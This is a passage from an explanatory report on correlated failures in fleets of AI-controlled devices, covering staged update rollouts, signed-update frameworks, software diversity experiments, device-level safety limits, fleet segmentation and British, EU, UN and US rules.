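Suppose that one update in 1,000 is that bad and hackers break into one device in 100,000 each day. They would break into 0.003% of the fleet during a three-day wait, far less than the 0.1% expected loss from an immediate release. If they break into one device in 1,000 each day, the same wait would let them into 0.3% of the fleet and do more harm than good. But a one-hour trial would let them into only about 0.004%, and an hour would have been plenty of time to notice the CrowdStrike crashes.

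An urgent fix therefore seldom justifies skipping the trial altogether. The inequality leaves out the extra harm when many devices fail at once, which either a bad update or a coordinated attack could cause. It also treats all devices alike, but a maker might send the fix quickly to devices that are easy to reach from the internet and more slowly to those that could injure someone if they failed.

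A short trial won't reveal rare faults, so an urgent fix should change as little as possible. Google recommends keeping all updates small because small updates are easier to reverse. A carmaker that needs to close a security hole shouldn't put new driving-model weights in the same package, since the weights need much longer testing, which would delay the security fix too long.

### Keeping out forged updates

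An intruder who can send updates has no reason to follow the maker's staged rollout. The Update Framework limits what an intruder can do with one stolen key by dividing authority among several keys. One set of keys signs the list of approved files, and another signs a record of the latest versions. A third signs a statement that soon expires, which prevents an intruder from hiding new updates by resending old records. The root keys determine which other keys are valid, and the maker should keep them offline. The maker can also require several people to sign a change before devices accept it.

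The Uptane standard adapts the same ideas to vehicles. A carmaker keeps approved software in an Image repository and makes the most important signatures with offline keys. A separate Director repository uses online keys to sign instructions telling each vehicle which software to install. A car computer that performs the full checks accepts an update only if both repositories have authorised it. An intruder who takes over the Director can therefore misuse approved software but can't add a malicious file. Simple car computers that check only the Director's signature have weaker protection.

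Uptane's guidance suggests that a carmaker with eight administrators require at least five of them to sign changes to the root keys. This makes it much harder to steal or misuse the keys, but it doesn't help if all five make the same mistake. The Update Framework treats the contents of files as "opaque", so, like any other signature check, it can accept a correctly signed driving model that ignores stopped school buses.

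Separate approvals can reduce mistakes if keyholders refuse to sign until they see the test results. Uptane recommends testing software on reserved vehicles before releasing it to the rest, and the Director can send it to those vehicles first. A maker could require another person's approval at each later stage, so that one engineer couldn't release an update to the whole fleet by accident.

### Why going back can be difficult

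Security and easy rollback partly conflict. An attacker may try to reinstall an old version that has a known weakness, so Uptane normally makes a car reject software with a lower release number than its current version. This also stops the maker from simply sending the previous version after a bad update.

The maker can avoid the problem by giving every version the same release number, but then an intruder who controls the Director can also install obsolete software. Uptane advises against this and recommends raising the number whenever cars must not return to an older version. If the maker later needs to return to one, someone with the offline keys has to approve the old software under a higher number. The maker should practise this in advance, because the people with the keys may be asleep or on holiday when the fleet fails.

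A car also has many computers, and a rollback that succeeds on only some of them may leave it with versions that don't work together. Uptane does not guarantee that a group of updates will succeed or fail as a unit. It suggests having one computer check that all the others are ready before any of them switches versions, which requires enough storage to keep the old versions. To roll back an AI model, the maker may also need to restore the old camera settings and the old code that prepares the model's inputs.

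## Does using different models and software prevent simultaneous failure?

Using different models in different parts of a fleet can limit how many devices one fault stops, but it doesn't make the models' failures independent. Researchers have tested this mainly on ordinary programs, and more recently on AI-written ones. In the main experiments, separately written versions of the same program failed on the same inputs several times more often than chance would predict. Running several versions also means more faults to find and repair, so engineers have argued for decades about whether diversity is worth the extra work.

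### The case for diversity

By 2003, nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft Windows. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer et al., 2003) compared this to farmers all growing the same crop, which one disease can wipe out. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because almost every computer they reached had the same weakness. Spare equipment didn't help because it had that weakness too. The paper proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry.

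The publisher was a trade association that had criticized Microsoft during antitrust proceedings, although it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. The authors overstated the value of the 50% limit, since losing half of a country's hospital computers at once would still be a disaster. But the CrowdStrike outage supports their main point, because it did not affect Macs or Linux machines.

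*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing fails. In its model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same applicants. Each firm can have its own recruiters rank the applicants or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor, who sells both firms the same one.

Suppose two firms take turns hiring from three applicants, one excellent and two equally poor. Each firm's recruiters rank the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, and an algorithm that either firm can buy does so 70% of the time. When a ranking is wrong, the excellent applicant is equally likely to be second or third. If both firms use their own recruiters, one of them hires the excellent applicant 88% of the time. If both use the algorithm, this falls to 85%, because when the shared ranking is wrong,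 the second firm takes the next name on it, whereas its own recruiters would have ranked the applicants independently. Each firm does better by buying the algorithm, whatever the other does, but when both buy it, both do worse than if they had used their own recruiters.

This result is relevant to devices that compete for something scarce, such as an hour of cheap electricity. It doesn't apply to cars that each have to recognise a stop sign, because one car recognising the sign doesn't make it harder for the others to do so. The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that sharing an algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

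### The case for one system

Schneier (2010), who co-wrote the 2003 report, later argued in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert staff. He also doubted that two systems add much diversity, since potatoes in South America are resilient because there are hundreds of varieties. Bradner (2004) calculated that an organisation with ten unrelated operating systems would expose only about 10% of its machines to any one flaw, but thought it almost impossible to find more than three. A robotaxi company would probably struggle to find even two driving systems good enough to use.

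Schneier also argued that a diverse network can be less secure, because an intruder needs to break only its weakest part. This argument works well for an office network, where one compromised computer may give access to the rest. It is weaker for a fleet of cars or heat pumps if the devices can't reach each other. An intruder would then have more versions to try, but breaking one would give control of only the devices that run it.

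A single version is also easier to repair. When Waymo corrected its construction-zone fault in June 2026, one release fixed the whole fleet within two weeks. With four unrelated driving models, its engineers would have had to check each model for the fault and test a separate correction for each one that had it. Four models also need more testing before release. If it takes 30,000 simulated encounters with a stopped school bus to find a rare error in one model, the same test for four models takes 120,000. After release, each model runs on only a quarter of the cars, so a rare fault in it takes about four times as long to appear.

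Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, recommended a compromise in which everyone runs the same software, but a program automatically varies each copy. Microsoft announced a form of this for Windows Vista, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). If each computer arranges its memory differently, an attack that relies on finding something at a fixed address will fail on most of them.

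Varying the memory layout across devices protects against certain attacks, but not against bad decisions. A driving model that misjudges a school bus will misjudge it wherever its weights are stored in memory. For physical devices, varying the settings is more useful. Germany did this with its older solar inverters without having to develop a second kind of inverter.

### Four versions in one fleet

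Suppose that a software version has a 1% chance each year of a fault that stops every device running it. If the whole fleet runs one version, the operator loses everything about once a century. Now suppose that four versions each run on a quarter of the fleet, and that their faults are independent. The chance that at least one version fails in a given year is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%.

Failures are therefore almost four times as frequent, but nearly all of them affect only a quarter of the devices. The average loss is 1% of the fleet per year in both cases.

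Whether the operator should prefer four versions depends on how the harm grows with the number of failed devices. If a fleet of home batteries supplies 2 GW and the grid has 1 GW in reserve, the grid can cover the loss of a quarter of the batteries but not all of them, so four versions are much safer. But if each incident has a large fixed cost, such as a recall or a suspended permit, the operator would rather have one incident per century than four. A quarter of a very large fleet may also be too much to lose. About 100 stopped taxis caused serious trouble in Wuhan, and a quarter of Waymo's planned 20,000 cars would be 5,000.

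The calculation also assumes that each of the four versions is as reliable as the one they replace. If the operator divides the same testing budget among them and each version's yearly risk of failure rises to 2%, at least one version will fail in 7.8% of years and the average loss will double.

If each of the four versions has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and their faults are independent, the chance that all four fail in the same year is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. The next table keeps each version's risk at 1% but assumes that some faults affect all four at once.

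| Share of each version's faults common to all four | Chance per year that any version fails | Chance per year that all four fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 3.9% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1% | 1 in 100 |

If the four versions share just 1% of their faults, the whole fleet fails 10,000 times as often as it would if they failed independently, though still only a hundredth as often as with one version. If they share 10%, the fleet fails a tenth as often as with one version, and adding a fifth version would help almost not at all, because it would presumably have the same shared faults.

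An operator can't find out which row applies by waiting for whole fleets to fail. With 1% of faults in common, such a failure would happen once every 10,000 years on average. Butler and Finelli similarly argue, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no practical experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Researchers can, however, test whether separately written programs fail on the same inputs.

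### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams each write a version of the same program. In this method, called N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority answer. Some systems used two versions and compared their results. The Airbus A310 controlled its wing flaps this way, and Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red if their results differed. In a fleet, each device would usually run only one version, but the operator would still rely on the versions not failing together.

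*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simulated anti-missile system, which decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

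Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was correct on 99% of the inputs. Based on their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs if their failures had been independent. This happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, including two on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed occurred at both universities. The program by the student with the most experience of similar systems contained several of them.

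The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked it so strongly that the two researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Diversity can still be useful despite the result, particularly for a fleet. If an operator had divided its devices equally among the 27 programs, no input in the experiment would have stopped more than 30% of them. If every device had run the same program, any input that made it fail would have stopped every device that received it.

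### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Programmers, like copies of an AI model, can make the same mistakes without communicating, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the effect for separately written programs. Imagine all the programs that competent people might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. If you pick two of these programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

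E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Independence would give only the first term. The second is the variance in difficulty.

Suppose two driving models never fail in 99% of situations, but each has a 10% chance of failing in the other 1%, such as heavy snow. Each model then fails in one situation in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all situations, both would fail together in one situation in a million. But both fail only in the same 1%, so even if their failures there are independent, the joint rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as high. Road works may be another such situation, since both driving models in the *Safe2Drive* tests handled them poorly.

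Eckhardt and Lee calculated how much shared failures could weaken a majority vote. In one of their examples, a single program fails on one input in 5,000. A vote among five programs reduces failures about a hundredfold, but if the programs failed independently, it would reduce them more than a hundred-thousandfold. Reaching fewer than one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, instead of the five needed if failures were independent. A vote can also be less reliable than a single program. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a program chosen at random has a 40% chance of being right, but the majority of a large group will almost certainly be wrong.

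The formula assumes that the programs all come from the same population. Ghanem cites work by Littlewood and Miller, who showed that programs developed with deliberately different methods could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent, provided the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concludes that diversity clearly gives some improvement over a single version, but that researchers disagree about how much. The improvement is hard to measure for a particular system.

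### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 of a million inputs, but this happened on 429. Changing the language made little difference, since almost all of these inputs caused several programs in each language to fail.

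Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 inputs for a single program to 131. But one program's 10,469 failures made up more than half of the single-program total, and any two better programs could outvote it. Voting protected much less against the geometry error that many programs shared. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, about as many as a typical program with that error.

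In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming problems. They first discarded programs that failed three basic tests. The remaining programs solved a problem completely 88% of the time, and a vote among five raised this to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. Voting among five programs from the same model achieved only 24% of it. Using different programming languages or instructions helped much less than using different models.

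Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest numbers a problem allowed. That is a bad sign for fleets because unusual conditions, such as a citywide blackout, are the most likely to affect many devices at once. Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that programs with different patterns of failure often contained the same underlying mistake.

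No mixture of models beat the best single one. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of the problems that its programs entered, compared with 97% for its strongest combination with another model. Similarly, in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, none of the programs that OpenAI's Codex wrote failed on any input. An operator who adds a weaker model for diversity may have more failures overall. The mixture could still be worthwhile if it prevents the whole fleet from stopping, but the operator should first compare it with the best model alone.

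### What makes two AI models different?

Ghanem lists the main things that AI systems can share, and the table adapts this list to physical devices.

| What the operator changes | Faults this could separate | What may stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, by training again from a new random start | Quirks of one training run | Gaps in the training data |
| Training data | Gaps or errors in one collection | Situations that are hard for any model |
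| Base model | Weaknesses inherited from the original model | Public data that both base models learned from |
| Vendor | One company's bad update or server outage | Data, base models and parts suppliers |
| Type of sensor | Conditions that blind one type, such as low sun for a camera | The model that plans the response |
| Learned model, with a rule-based backup | Errors that learned models have in common | A wrong requirement or faulty sensor readings |

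Using a different vendor is the easiest change to verify, but the paired-agent experiment suggested that it may do little to keep models from making the same errors. Ghanem cites an analysis of 331,000 programs written by nine models from several vendors. At least 62% of the programs had security weaknesses, and the models made broadly the same kinds of error. A second vendor still helps against a bad update or a failed server, as long as the two vendors don't depend on the same cloud service.

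In the closest test on a vehicle, Nagao and Machida used a simulated car and found that changing the network removed more of the shared errors than moving the camera did. But every input was an ordinary camera image, so the result doesn't show how much an operator would gain from adding radar or lidar. Those sensors work on different physical principles from cameras, so they are a more promising source of the forced diversity that Littlewood and Miller described.

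A rule-based backup differs even more from a learned model, because it has no training data. Ghanem argues that the weakness of such checks is coverage rather than independence, since they catch only the kinds of fault they were written to catch. Nuclear plants commonly use several different protection channels, each able to shut the reactor down. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, warn that software-free alternatives are disappearing for many functions, because even simple sensors now contain software. Two channels that appear different could therefore contain the same faulty code.

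Using different models and software does not help if every version follows the same bad instruction. Buying inverters from different manufacturers could not have prevented Germany's 50.2 Hz problem, because the rules set the same limit for all of them. Different models would also have done little to shorten the queue for remote help in San Francisco if all the cars had still requested help from the same team. An operator that wants four independent groups of cars therefore also has to separate the services that support them, which engineers call segmentation.

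An operator can measure how different two models are by running both on the same recorded events. Suppose each fails on 100 of 100,000 events. If the failures were independent, the models would probably never fail on the same event. If both fail on 30 of the same events, the second model would have handled only 70 of the first one's 100 failures. Ghanem recommends repeating the measurement after every model update, because models that used to fail on different events may start failing on the same ones.

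Operators can use recorded events to find mistakes in driving or heating decisions, but not to estimate the chance that a bad update or an expired certificate disables two versions in the same week. That chance depends on how the companies build and release their software, and neither the programming experiments nor the camera test measured it. Small changes in it greatly change the results in the four-version table, so an operator would be unwise to plan around a chance of simultaneous failure close to one in 100 million.

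## What protects people when the shared controller is wrong?

The best protection is a limit built into each device that the shared controller can't override, because it works even before anyone notices the fault. Such a limit protects the device's user better than it protects the grid or the surrounding traffic, so operators also need to restrict how many devices one command can reach. Few laws require this yet. Britain is introducing duties that depend on how much electrical load a company controls, while EU cybersecurity law, UN vehicle rules and US recalls mostly deal with one product or one company at a time.

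### Limits on the device

An electric water heater's thermostat might follow instructions from a shared model, but a separate switch cuts the power if the water gets dangerously hot. In many heaters, this switch contains a piece of metal that bends as it warms and opens the circuit. The switch has no software, so no update or command can change it.

Engineers can also write limits in software, such as a top speed for a robot or a minimum charge for a home battery. But if one over-the-air update can replace both the model and its limits, a bad update can break both at once. A maker can avoid this by keeping the limits on a separate chip, with its own signing keys and a slower release process. Limits that nobody can change remotely are risky too, as Germany found when it had to repair its solar inverters.

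A power limit on each device doesn't automatically make the fleet safe for the grid. A million 7 kW chargers can all start in the same second without any of them exceeding its rating. To protect the grid, each device also needs a limit on how fast it changes its power. Suppose a million home batteries can each charge or discharge at 5 kW. If they all switched from charging to discharging at once, the balance between supply and demand would shift by 10 GW. If each battery could change by only 1 kW a minute, the same switch would take ten minutes, and the balance would shift by about 17 MW a second.

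Lakshminarayana and colleagues recommend such ramp limits alongside random delays like those Britain requires for car chargers. They also suggest that appliances measure the grid frequency themselves and draw less power when it falls. For example, a charger might reduce its power steadily from full at 49.9 Hz to zero at 49.4 Hz. A million such chargers drawing 7 GW would cut demand by 1.4 GW for each 0.1 Hz drop in that range, and they wouldn't need a network connection to do it.

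This response has to be gradual, because chargers that all switched off at the same frequency would repeat Germany's 50.2 Hz problem in reverse. A ramp limit could also slow the chargers' response when the grid needs it to be fast. A designer might therefore apply the ramp limit to commands that arrive over the network but not to the device's own response to frequency.

### Working without the network

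A device should also be able to work when it can't reach the shared controller. For example, a heat pump can follow its own thermostat, and a battery can follow a stored timetable. A command that switches a device off can include an expiry time. If the server fails after switching off a million heat pumps, they return to normal within, say, half an hour without a new command. Each one needs a slightly different expiry time or an added random wait, to avoid a surge in demand from all of them restarting at once.

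An independent shut-off lets a person stop a device regardless of what its controller is doing. On a factory robot, this is usually an emergency-stop button that removes power from the motors. A single button for the whole fleet would create a new common cause of failure, because a false alarm, a mistaken click or an intruder could stop every device. It would be safer for each command to stop only one region and for any wider stop to need a second person's approval.

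### What a safe fallback looks like

The right fallback depends on how quickly people come to harm if the device stops, and how quickly if it carries on.

A heater can nearly always switch off safely for a while, because a house cools slowly. But if it stays off during a long cold spell, pipes can freeze and frail people can become dangerously cold. The local thermostat should therefore have a minimum temperature as well as a maximum, and restart the heating at that minimum even if the shared model has switched it off.

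A car in a traffic lane has much less time. Stopping on the spot is simple, but it leaves passengers in live traffic, as the Wuhan stoppage did on elevated roads. Pulling over first is usually better, but the sensors, steering and brakes may have to keep working for half a minute. To do this after a serious fault, the car needs a backup computer and power supply that don't depend on the network. If the driving model is at fault, the backup also needs a different model or a set of simple rules, since a copy of the same model would probably make the same mistake.

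Some medical devices can't safely stop. A patient who depends on a ventilator may die within minutes if it switches off, so the ventilator should continue with settings that a clinician has approved, run on a battery if necessary and sound an alarm. An insulin pump is more difficult because too much insulin can make blood sugar dangerously low, and too little can make the patient seriously ill within hours. Many automated pumps return to a preset background dose when they lose the signal from the glucose sensor.

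Alarms work less well when many devices fail together. Suppose a hospital has 40 ventilators running the same model, and a bad update sends them all into fallback mode. If each check takes a nurse two minutes and five nurses are free, checking them all takes 16 minutes. Waymo's remote staff had a similar problem during the San Francisco blackout. When a maker tests one ventilator, a nurse may arrive within a minute, but the fallback has to keep patients safe for as long as they might wait when all the ventilators fail together.

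### Dividing the fleet into segments

Operators can limit how far a fault or breach spreads by segmenting the control system, so that each part can reach only some of the devices. *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (Kuroptev, Steinke and Karangelos, 2026) tested this in a simulation of public car charging in Germany, using official data on 6.6 GW of chargers and a reconstructed model of the transmission grid. Germany has more than 11,000 charging operators, but the 20 largest control 58% of the capacity. The simulation treated those 20 individually and assumed that nobody could break into the others.

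Without segmentation, breaches at two operators could overload two branches of the grid (transmission lines or transformers), and the N-1 rule covers the loss of only one. The researchers therefore looked for the smallest number of segments that would limit overloads to one branch, even if an intruder got into ten segments at once.

One method was to simulate the worst attack, split the segments that attack used, and repeat the process. It produced a plan with 70 segments. A much simpler rule, which divided each operator's chargers evenly into segments of no more than 50 MW, gave the same protection with 86 segments, or 23% more. But a regulator can state the simpler rule in one sentence, and an operator can follow it without a model of the national grid.

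The 23% figure compares the 50 MW rule with a good plan that may not be the best possible one. An exact method for finding the smallest number of segments didn't finish within 100 rounds on this case. On a small test grid, the exact method found a solution with 6 segments, while repeated splitting needed 7 and dividing every operator in half needed 10. If the German plan were also a sixth larger than necessary, the minimum would be 60 segments and the 50 MW rule would need 43% more. The true gap is probably smaller than 43%, because in an easier German case the exact method needed 21 segments and repeated splitting needed 22.

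How an operator divides its chargers into segments also matters. Giving each region its own segment worked badly in the simulation because one segment then controlled all of an operator's chargers in an area. Spreading the chargers at each location across all the operator's segments worked better. This should also help with ordinary faults, since losing one segment would leave every town with some working chargers.

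All these results assume that the segments share no weakness. If all 86 run the same software, an intruder who finds a flaw in one can use it against the rest. A faulty update sent to all of them will stop as many chargers as it would have without segmentation. Kuroptev and colleagues planned for ten breaches at once partly because a few vendors may supply the main components for many operators.

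The paper lists several ways to separate segments, including private networks, different staff, physical disconnection and independently developed hardware and software. Separate staff and accounts can stop a stolen password or a mistaken command from affecting the whole fleet, but they don't protect against a shared software flaw or an AI model's blind spot. Segments that run the same software can still be updated one at a time in a staged rollout.

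The study covers only public chargers and assumes they are used more heavily than today, by cars that can feed power back into the grid. It also leaves out voltage, which was the main problem in the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. The 50 MW limit is therefore a promising starting point for Germany, and other countries would need to repeat the calculation for their own grids.

### What the law requires

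The rules at the end of 2026 differ in who must comply and in whether the size of the fleet makes any difference.

| Rules | Who must comply | Does fleet size matter? | Is there a test for simultaneous failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British cybersecurity duties, planned for 2027 | Companies that remotely control cars, chargers, electric heating or batteries | Yes, they start at 300 MW | No set test |
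| British load control licence, compulsory from March 2028 | Companies that control home and small-business appliances to help balance the grid | Partly, since cybersecurity duties change at 300 MW | Companies must consider how their commands affect the grid |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products | No | No |
| EU NIS2 directive | Companies in energy and other critical sectors | No, it mainly uses staff numbers and finances | No set test |
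| EU inverter funding rules | Energy projects that receive EU money | No | No |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Carmakers, in countries that apply it | No | No |
| US vehicle recalls | Makers of vehicles and vehicle equipment | No | No |

### Britain: counting megawatts

Britain comes closest to regulating the size of a fleet. Its load controllers, the companies that remotely adjust how much electricity appliances use, currently have no legal cybersecurity duties. A bill before Parliament would make a load controller an essential service once it can control 300 MW. *Large Load Controllers* (2026), a consultation paper from the British energy department (DESNZ), proposes counting the maximum rated power of every device toward this threshold. An operator with just over 6,000 public chargers rated at 50 kW would exceed it, even if most were usually idle. This method is sensible because the devices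 may all switch on together in a correlated failure.

DESNZ expects the bill to become law in spring 2027 and take effect that autumn. It expects companies to meet the full cybersecurity profile by the end of 2029. The government estimates that the duties will apply to between 8 and 22 companies in the first year. An earlier policy paper, also called *Large load controllers*, describes an imaginary company that loses control of 500 MW of flexible demand to malware. Demand drops suddenly, triggering the grid's automatic frequency response. But the regulations don't prescribe particular technical measures, so a company would not have to test what happens when all its devices switch at once.

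Updates are the biggest gap. A manufacturer that only sends software updates to its appliances would not have to comply, and neither would a company that only sends out electricity prices. The consultation says load controllers should manage risks from their suppliers, but a bad update, or many devices responding to the same hour of cheap electricity, could change demand by as much as a load controller's command.

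Companies that control home appliances will also need a licence. According to DESNZ's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026), applications open in March 2027 and the licence becomes compulsory a year later. The licence includes a "load control check", which requires companies to consider what their commands could do to appliances and the wider grid. They must also use trusted data and look for irregularities. Of the 25 organisations that commented on this condition, 14 supported it and 6 opposed it, mostly because they found the wording too broad. The government kept it but explained that companies need only take reasonable steps against foreseeable risks. Midnight spikes in car charging are foreseeable because they have already happened, but an undiscovered flaw in a model might not be.

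Such a check could compare the grid operator's request with the commands a company is about to send, as Lakshminarayana and colleagues suggest. If the operator has asked for a 50 MW reduction and the company's AI model is about to switch off 500 MW of heat pumps, a separate program could block the command without having to identify the cause of the model's error.

Licence holders will also have to join the technical codes that govern Britain's grid, but the bodies that run those codes have not decided which requirements will apply to licence holders. These bodies could eventually require ramp limits. At launch, the licence will cover only a limited range of appliances, including private electric cars, according to *SSES proposed class exemptions from the requirement to hold a load control licence*. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that the government is also considering exemptions for small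 companies. Exemptions would save these companies money, but many of them could rent the same control platform and so depend on the same software.

### The European Union: products, companies and countries

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of connected products, however many they sell. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Makers must now report severe security incidents and any weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting. The Act's main design requirements apply from December 2027. Cars and medical devices mostly come under separate laws. Makers would probably not have to report a heating model that makes bad decisions but has no security weakness.

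The IEA lists two other EU laws that help protect inverters and similar equipment. The NIS2 directive covers charging operators and demand-response companies, among many others, but whether a company must comply depends mainly on its staff numbers and finances. A small software company could therefore control a lot of power and have fewer duties than a larger company that controls little. The EU's network code on cybersecurity handles this better because it classifies companies by how much a cyberattack on them could disrupt electricity flows between countries.

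The EU's restrictions on inverters depend on where the manufacturer is based. The European Commission refused to postpone its 1 November deadline despite warnings from investors and the renewable energy industry, according to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026). Off-grid projects have until April 2027, S&P Global reports. Wood Mackenzie estimates that the restrictions will affect more than 21 GW of European inverter demand between 2027 and 2030 (Energy Global, *Wood Mackenzie*). That is small compared with the more than 200 GW of Chinese-made inverters Europe already has.

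Wood Mackenzie expects the restrictions to reduce new solar and storage installations in Central and Eastern Europe by at least 5% through 2030. EU officials told Euronews in May that other suppliers could expand quite quickly, and Wood Mackenzie agrees that total manufacturing capacity should be enough. But some buyers in the region said they might have to wait months for suitable products. Reuters reports that some EU officials also accept that the restrictions could slow solar construction and raise its cost.

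A broader law is still under negotiation. The proposal would let the Commission exclude high-risk suppliers from the EU market (Jones Day, *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence*, 2026). Some governments doubt that the EU has this power, since national security is a matter for member states. By the end of November, they had reportedly dropped a plan to label whole countries as cybersecurity risks (Kitson, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks*, 2026). Chinese manufacturers could still face restrictions in critical infrastructure (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026).

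Some other countries have narrower rules. The IEA reports that a US defence law passed in December 2025 bars using its funds to buy Chinese inverters. In India, subsidised rooftop inverters may send data only to servers in the country. Like the EU's funding restrictions, these rules do not limit how much capacity one approved manufacturer can control, so a European company could have remote access to 20 GW of inverters and still comply.

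### Cars: rules for updates and recalls

In the EU, Japan and many other countries, but not in the United States, UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to get their system for managing software updates approved by the authorities before they can sell a new type of car. The company has to protect updates from tampering, keep records of software versions and assess whether each update affects safety. If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to return to its previous version or enter a safe state. A companion rule, Regulation No. 155, covers cybersecurity.

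The regulation sets the same duties for a thousand cars as for a million and doesn't require a staged rollout. Its safe-state requirement helps a car that loses power during installation. It would not help if a million cars successfully installed a model that was worse at recognising school buses, unless the carmaker's own safety assessment had found the problem.

US law relies more on action after a fault appears. Carmakers certify their own vehicles and don't need approval before sending an update. Once a company determines that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to notify NHTSA and must offer a free repair. NHTSA can also investigate a suspected defect and order a recall. Other agencies can order recalls of household products and medical devices.

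Recalls work best for scattered failures, such as those from Waymo's construction-zone fault. If a fault stopped every car within an hour, a recall would come too late to prevent it and would mainly help prevent a repeat. A recall also might not fix a shortage of remote staff, since the cars themselves might have no defect.

### Should regulators limit how much one operator controls?

None of these rules sets a maximum fleet size. There is a reasonable argument for one on a power grid, because grid operators already keep enough reserve to survive the sudden loss of their largest power station. If no company controlled more power than that station supplies, the reserve could probably cover the failure of any one company's whole fleet, provided that nothing else went wrong and the power lines could carry the changed flows.

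The argument against a cap is that large operators can often afford better protection. According to DESNZ's figures, the planned British rules would make each large load controller spend roughly £200,000 more a year on cybersecurity. That is about 70p per kilowatt for a company controlling 300 MW, but a company controlling 30 MW would pay about £7 per kilowatt if it spent the same amount. A large fleet also reveals rare faults sooner, and its operator can correct them with one release.

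Companies could also easily satisfy a cap on company size without making anyone safer. A company with 2 GW could split into ten, and all ten could rent the same control platform and install the same updates. A better rule would limit how much capacity one login, command or update can reach. A company could then grow to any size, as long as it divided its capacity into segments that each stayed under the limit.

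The cost depends mainly on how different the segments have to be. Suppose that separate accounts, servers and staff cost £100,000 a year for each 50 MW segment. That is £2 per kilowatt, or £14 a year for a 7 kW home charger. DESNZ estimates that smart charging at home can save a driver £330 a year, so the driver would keep most of the benefit. But if each segment needed independently developed software costing £5 million a year, the cost would be £700 per charger, more than twice the saving. These segment costs are invented, but they suggest that regulators could require separate accounts and update schedules in large fleets long before they could require different software in every segment.

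Too strict a limit could also deprive the grid of useful help. Britain wants 10 to 12 GW of flexible demand from homes and businesses by 2030, up from 2.5 GW in 2023, and some of it could replace reserve that power stations now provide. With segments of at most 50 MW, 12 GW would need at least 240 of them. That seems manageable if each one mostly needs another account and server, but much less so if it means hiring another team.

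Robotaxis need a different measure, because a stalled car's effect on a city depends little on its power rating. China's permit freeze temporarily stopped companies from expanding, but a lasting limit could depend on how many stalled cars a company can clear from the road within an hour. A company that wanted a larger fleet would then have to hire more recovery staff or show that its cars could pull over without help.

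In both cases, a regulator would need evidence that the protection works. It could require a charging operator to shut down one segment's servers and confirm that the other segments keep running and the disconnected chargers fall back safely. A robotaxi company could disconnect a group of empty cars on a closed course and count how many pull over by themselves.
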